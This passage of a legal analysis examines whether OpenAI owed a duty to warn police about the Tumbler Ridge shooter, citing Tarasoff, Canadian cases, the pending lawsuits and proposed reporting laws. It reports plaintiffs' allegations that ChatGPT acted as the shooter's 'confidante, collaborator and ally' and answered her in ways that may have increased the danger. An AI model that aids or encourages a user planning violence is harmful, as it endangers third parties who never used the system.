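Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that they could have a case against the therapists. Ordinarily, nobody has a duty to control another person or to warn people that person endangers. The court relied on an exception for someone who has a "special relationship" with either the dangerous person or the potential victim, and held that a therapist has one with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care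 to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court said that a patient's confidentiality ends when the public is in danger.

In Tarasoff, the therapist Moore called the police, but they let Poddar go, and the call failed to protect his victim. The court faulted the therapists for not warning her, and it held that the officers had no special relationship that made them liable. The case is nonetheless sometimes cited as if it simply required therapists to call the police.

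### Does the duty extend to OpenAI?

To win on this theory, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to persuade a court that OpenAI's relationship with Van Rootselaar was special in a similar way. Several of their allegations support that claim. The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that the family of Maya Gebala described ChatGPT as the shooter's "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally". Bond reports that the September complaints describe the investigators as "trained threat-assessment professionals", which makes them sound more like Moore than like a telephone company's staff. OpenAI monitored its users, could cut them off, and already had a procedure for telling the police, so making a report would have taken little effort.

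The judge's description of the case could also help them. In her sealing decision, Corley wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a person who had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If Van Rootselaar gave her age truthfully, she did so either on the first account or between the June 2025 ban and her 18th birthday in August. If she did so on the first account, OpenAI's reviewers could have known the user was a troubled minor, which a court might think called for more care.

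There are serious objections to treating OpenAI like a therapist. A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, meets that person and has professional training in judging danger. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, and in most cases no person had read what they wrote. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California found no special relationship between a social website and a user who died after buying drugs through it. A chatbot that replies like a friend is different from a message board, but the question of how different is new.

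California later narrowed the duty even for therapists, which is a more basic problem for the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if he was released. The county released him, and he killed one within a day. The state's highest court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, the neighbours or the boy's mother, because he had threatened no identifiable person. A statute passed in 1985 limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

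Van Rootselaar reportedly named a mall in June 2025, but later attacked her family and her old school. A therapist who heard the same things might well escape liability under this statute, so the plaintiffs are in effect asking for a wider duty for a software company than California imposes on psychologists. They can answer that the legislature gave therapists special protection because therapy depends on confidentiality, and that OpenAI is not entitled to that protection. They can also argue that *Thompson* made more sense when the remedy was a warning to potential victims, whereas police can investigate someone without knowing whom that person might attack.

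California courts also weigh policy arguments, even after finding a special relationship. A duty might prompt companies to report weak cases to avoid lawsuits. It could also discourage them from reviewing alarming chats, since a company that never reads them never learns of the danger. The plaintiffs' best reply is probably that neither concern applies to the June decision, because OpenAI had already reviewed the chats and its staff had discussed going to the police, and that courts could limit the duty to companies that actually know of a serious danger.

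An argument based on Tarasoff alone looks difficult under existing California law, though not hopeless. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could prove that ChatGPT made the shooter more dangerous, because someone who helps create a danger generally owes a duty of ordinary care even without a special relationship. The special relationship rule applies to people who fail to protect others from a danger they did not create.

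### If Canadian law applies

A California court can hear a case but apply another place's law, so the victims' rights may depend on the law of British Columbia. Canadian courts have seriously considered the Tarasoff idea but have not adopted a general duty to warn.

In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people who host a party do not owe a duty to road users whom a drunken guest later injures. The court described three situations in which the law tends to require someone to act: when they have created or control a risk and invited others into it, when they supervise or control a vulnerable person, and when they perform a public function or run a business that carries responsibilities to the public. The plaintiffs could try to fit OpenAI into any of these, most naturally the last, but none obviously covers a chatbot company and strangers in Tumbler Ridge.

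In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man charged with aggravated sexual assault told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he had planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this despite the confidentiality between lawyer and client. The court asked whether the danger was clear, serious and imminent, which is close to OpenAI's test, and required an identifiable person or group to be at risk. But it did not require a fixed date for a threat to count as imminent, because a clear and serious enough threat could create the necessary sense of urgency about some time in the future.

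The decision permitted disclosure but did not require it. It still weakens any suggestion that "imminent" must mean within days. Under the Supreme Court's reading, visitors to a named mall might have been an identifiable group, and the lack of a date would not by itself have ruled out disclosure.

### The other claims

Three further theories matter in the litigation, and they depend on the June decision to different degrees.

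Negligent undertaking means taking on a job that protects other people and doing it carelessly. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI chose to screen chats for violence and so had to do it carefully. The usual rule also requires that the carelessness increased the danger, that the victims or someone else relied on the protection, or that the company had taken over someone else's duty. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was screening anything, so reliance is hard to prove. It is also unclear whether reading the chats and staying silent left anyone in more danger than never reading them.

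Under California law, a maker can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful, and bystanders can sue as well as customers. In a product defect claim over ChatGPT, the plaintiffs would rely on how it answered the shooter and how easily she returned after the ban. This claim could succeed even if they lost every argument about the referral. OpenAI can argue that a conversation is not a "product" or that it is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product claim proceed against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

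The April complaints allege aiding and abetting, according to Bond. This is the most accusatory claim, and it generally requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help or encouragement. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim under an anti-terrorism law against platforms that had failed to remove Islamic State users. Silence like OpenAI's in June 2025 would rarely count as help. ChatGPT's replies might, but a court would then have to decide whether OpenAI "knew" something that only its software had processed. OpenAI says that no one there knew of the second account until after the attack.

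Plaintiffs must also prove causation for each of these claims, which is especially hard if they argue that a call to the police would have stopped her.

### Where the lawsuits stand

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Maya Gebala's family sues OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia |
| April | Families of seven victims, Gebala's among them, sue OpenAI and Altman in California |
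| 2 September | Thirty people who were at the school file complaints in federal court in San Francisco |
| By 18 September | OpenAI files dozens of motions to move the dispute to British Columbia |
| 21 September | British Columbia files its own lawsuit in federal court in California |
| 3 December | Corley orders the release of most of the chats in the court record |
| 7 December | A filing in which OpenAI seeks dismissal becomes public |

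The September complaints brought the victims' claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. As of 8 December, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to report. The main ruling so far is Corley's order on the chats, which gave the two sides 14 days to meet to discuss how to file the passages on weapons under seal.

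OpenAI first argued that California was the wrong place to hear the lawsuit. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that British Columbia's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there. American courts can dismiss a case when a foreign court is available and clearly more convenient, and they give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. OpenAI's request to dismiss is reasonable because many witnesses are in Canada.

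But the province weakened part of that argument within days by suing in California itself. A judge may find it hard to accept that British Columbia's interests require a trial in British Columbia when its own government prefers San Francisco. OpenAI also took the opposite position when Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario over copyright. It wanted an American court, and it lost on appeal in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, because the cases involve different events and legal tests, but they suggest that convenience is not the company's only concern.

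Where the lawsuits are heard could matter a great deal to the families. Canada's Supreme Court caps damages for pain and suffering at a little under C$500,000 in today's money, and British Columbia's wrongful death law generally gives bereaved parents nothing for their grief. California juries can award far more. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits also have broader powers to question witnesses.

OpenAI's other main defence is that it had no obligation to warn the police, as IT之家 reported in December. It has made the same argument in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it also said it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That second argument is harder to make about Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI's staff had read the chats. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield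 OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow in Florida is also contesting OpenAI's attempt to rely on the First Amendment. Free speech may protect what a chatbot writes, but it is a weak defence against a claim that the company failed to alert the police.

None of these Florida arguments binds the California court. But judges elsewhere could still follow an early Florida ruling, since there are so few court decisions on chatbots and violence.

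### The politicians' response

Evan Solomon summoned OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February 2026, where the ministers of justice, public safety and culture joined him. They told the company they expected to hear about "concrete actions" within days, according to Global News. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, then threatened to regulate AI companies.

On 25 February Solomon said he would give OpenAI a chance to report back before ministers turned to legislation. He said several AI safety bills were in preparation, including an update of the privacy law, but gave no date. O'Leary sent a letter with her commitments the next day. Opposition members of Parliament and outside experts asked why the government had done so little in the three years since ChatGPT appeared.

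British Columbia was still dissatisfied seven months later. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said that the case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). This suggests that the federal government had not yet adopted the national reporting rule the province wanted. The coroner's inquest can make recommendations about AI companies, but those recommendations will not bind Parliament.

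In 2023, before the shooting, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts opened a joint investigation into how OpenAI collects and uses personal information through ChatGPT. Even a finding against the company would not establish when it should call the police.

California has passed two AI safety laws since June 2025. One, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The other, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", and to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents must involve something like a loss of control over a model or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured,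 or more than $1 billion in property damage. A user writing about a shooting would not normally trigger the reporting requirement.

### What a duty to report would have to settle

The Canadian government's 2021 proposal on online harms, which it later abandoned, included an option that would have required platforms to notify the RCMP if they had reasonable grounds to suspect an imminent risk of serious harm. The proposal excluded private messages. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which is in force, goes further. It requires a hosting service that comes to suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the authorities promptly, even if the crime is only "likely to take place". Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

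The table sets these rules beside the newer proposals. "Not settled" means that the idea is still an outline.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Penalty | Would it have covered the June 2025 account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's 2021 proposal | Reasonable grounds to suspect an imminent risk of serious harm | RCMP | Up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | No |
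| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime threatening life or safety | Police or courts in the EU | Up to 6% of global revenue | Not in Canada, though the trigger might have fitted |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk to life | Police or another authority | Up to $1 million | No |
| Eby's national standard | A minimum threshold, level not settled | Police | Not settled | Yes, if it works as he intends |
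| The Tyee's commission | Severe cases | Independent threat assessors | Not settled | Probably |
| Bélisle-Pipon's proposal | A threshold set by Parliament | Independent professionals | Not settled | Depends on the threshold |
| Marple's bank-style reports | Violent threats | Authorities | Not settled | Probably, if the messages about the mall count as a threat |

Some of the demands for a law would therefore not fix the problem that prompted them. A statute that copied OpenAI's June 2025 threshold would not have required the company to report this account. To require a report in such a case, Parliament would have to drop the condition that a threat be imminent, or define "imminent" as loosely as the Supreme Court did in *Smith v. Jones*. It would also have to decide whether the law covers private chats, and Geist expects the greatest damage to privacy if it does.

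A sensible law might also protect companies that report in good faith, specify what they must tell the user, and name one office in Canada to receive reports. These provisions would have been useful to a company in San Francisco with a worrying account in a small Canadian town. Without a single office, required reports could reach the wrong police force or arrive late.

Enforcement is also a problem. Global News reported that OpenAI had no Canadian office in February 2026, and that the privacy commissioner has said this makes foreign technology companies hard to investigate. To find violations, a regulator would need access to the cases a company decided not to report, but companies hold those files, often abroad. The public learned of this case only because somebody told a newspaper.
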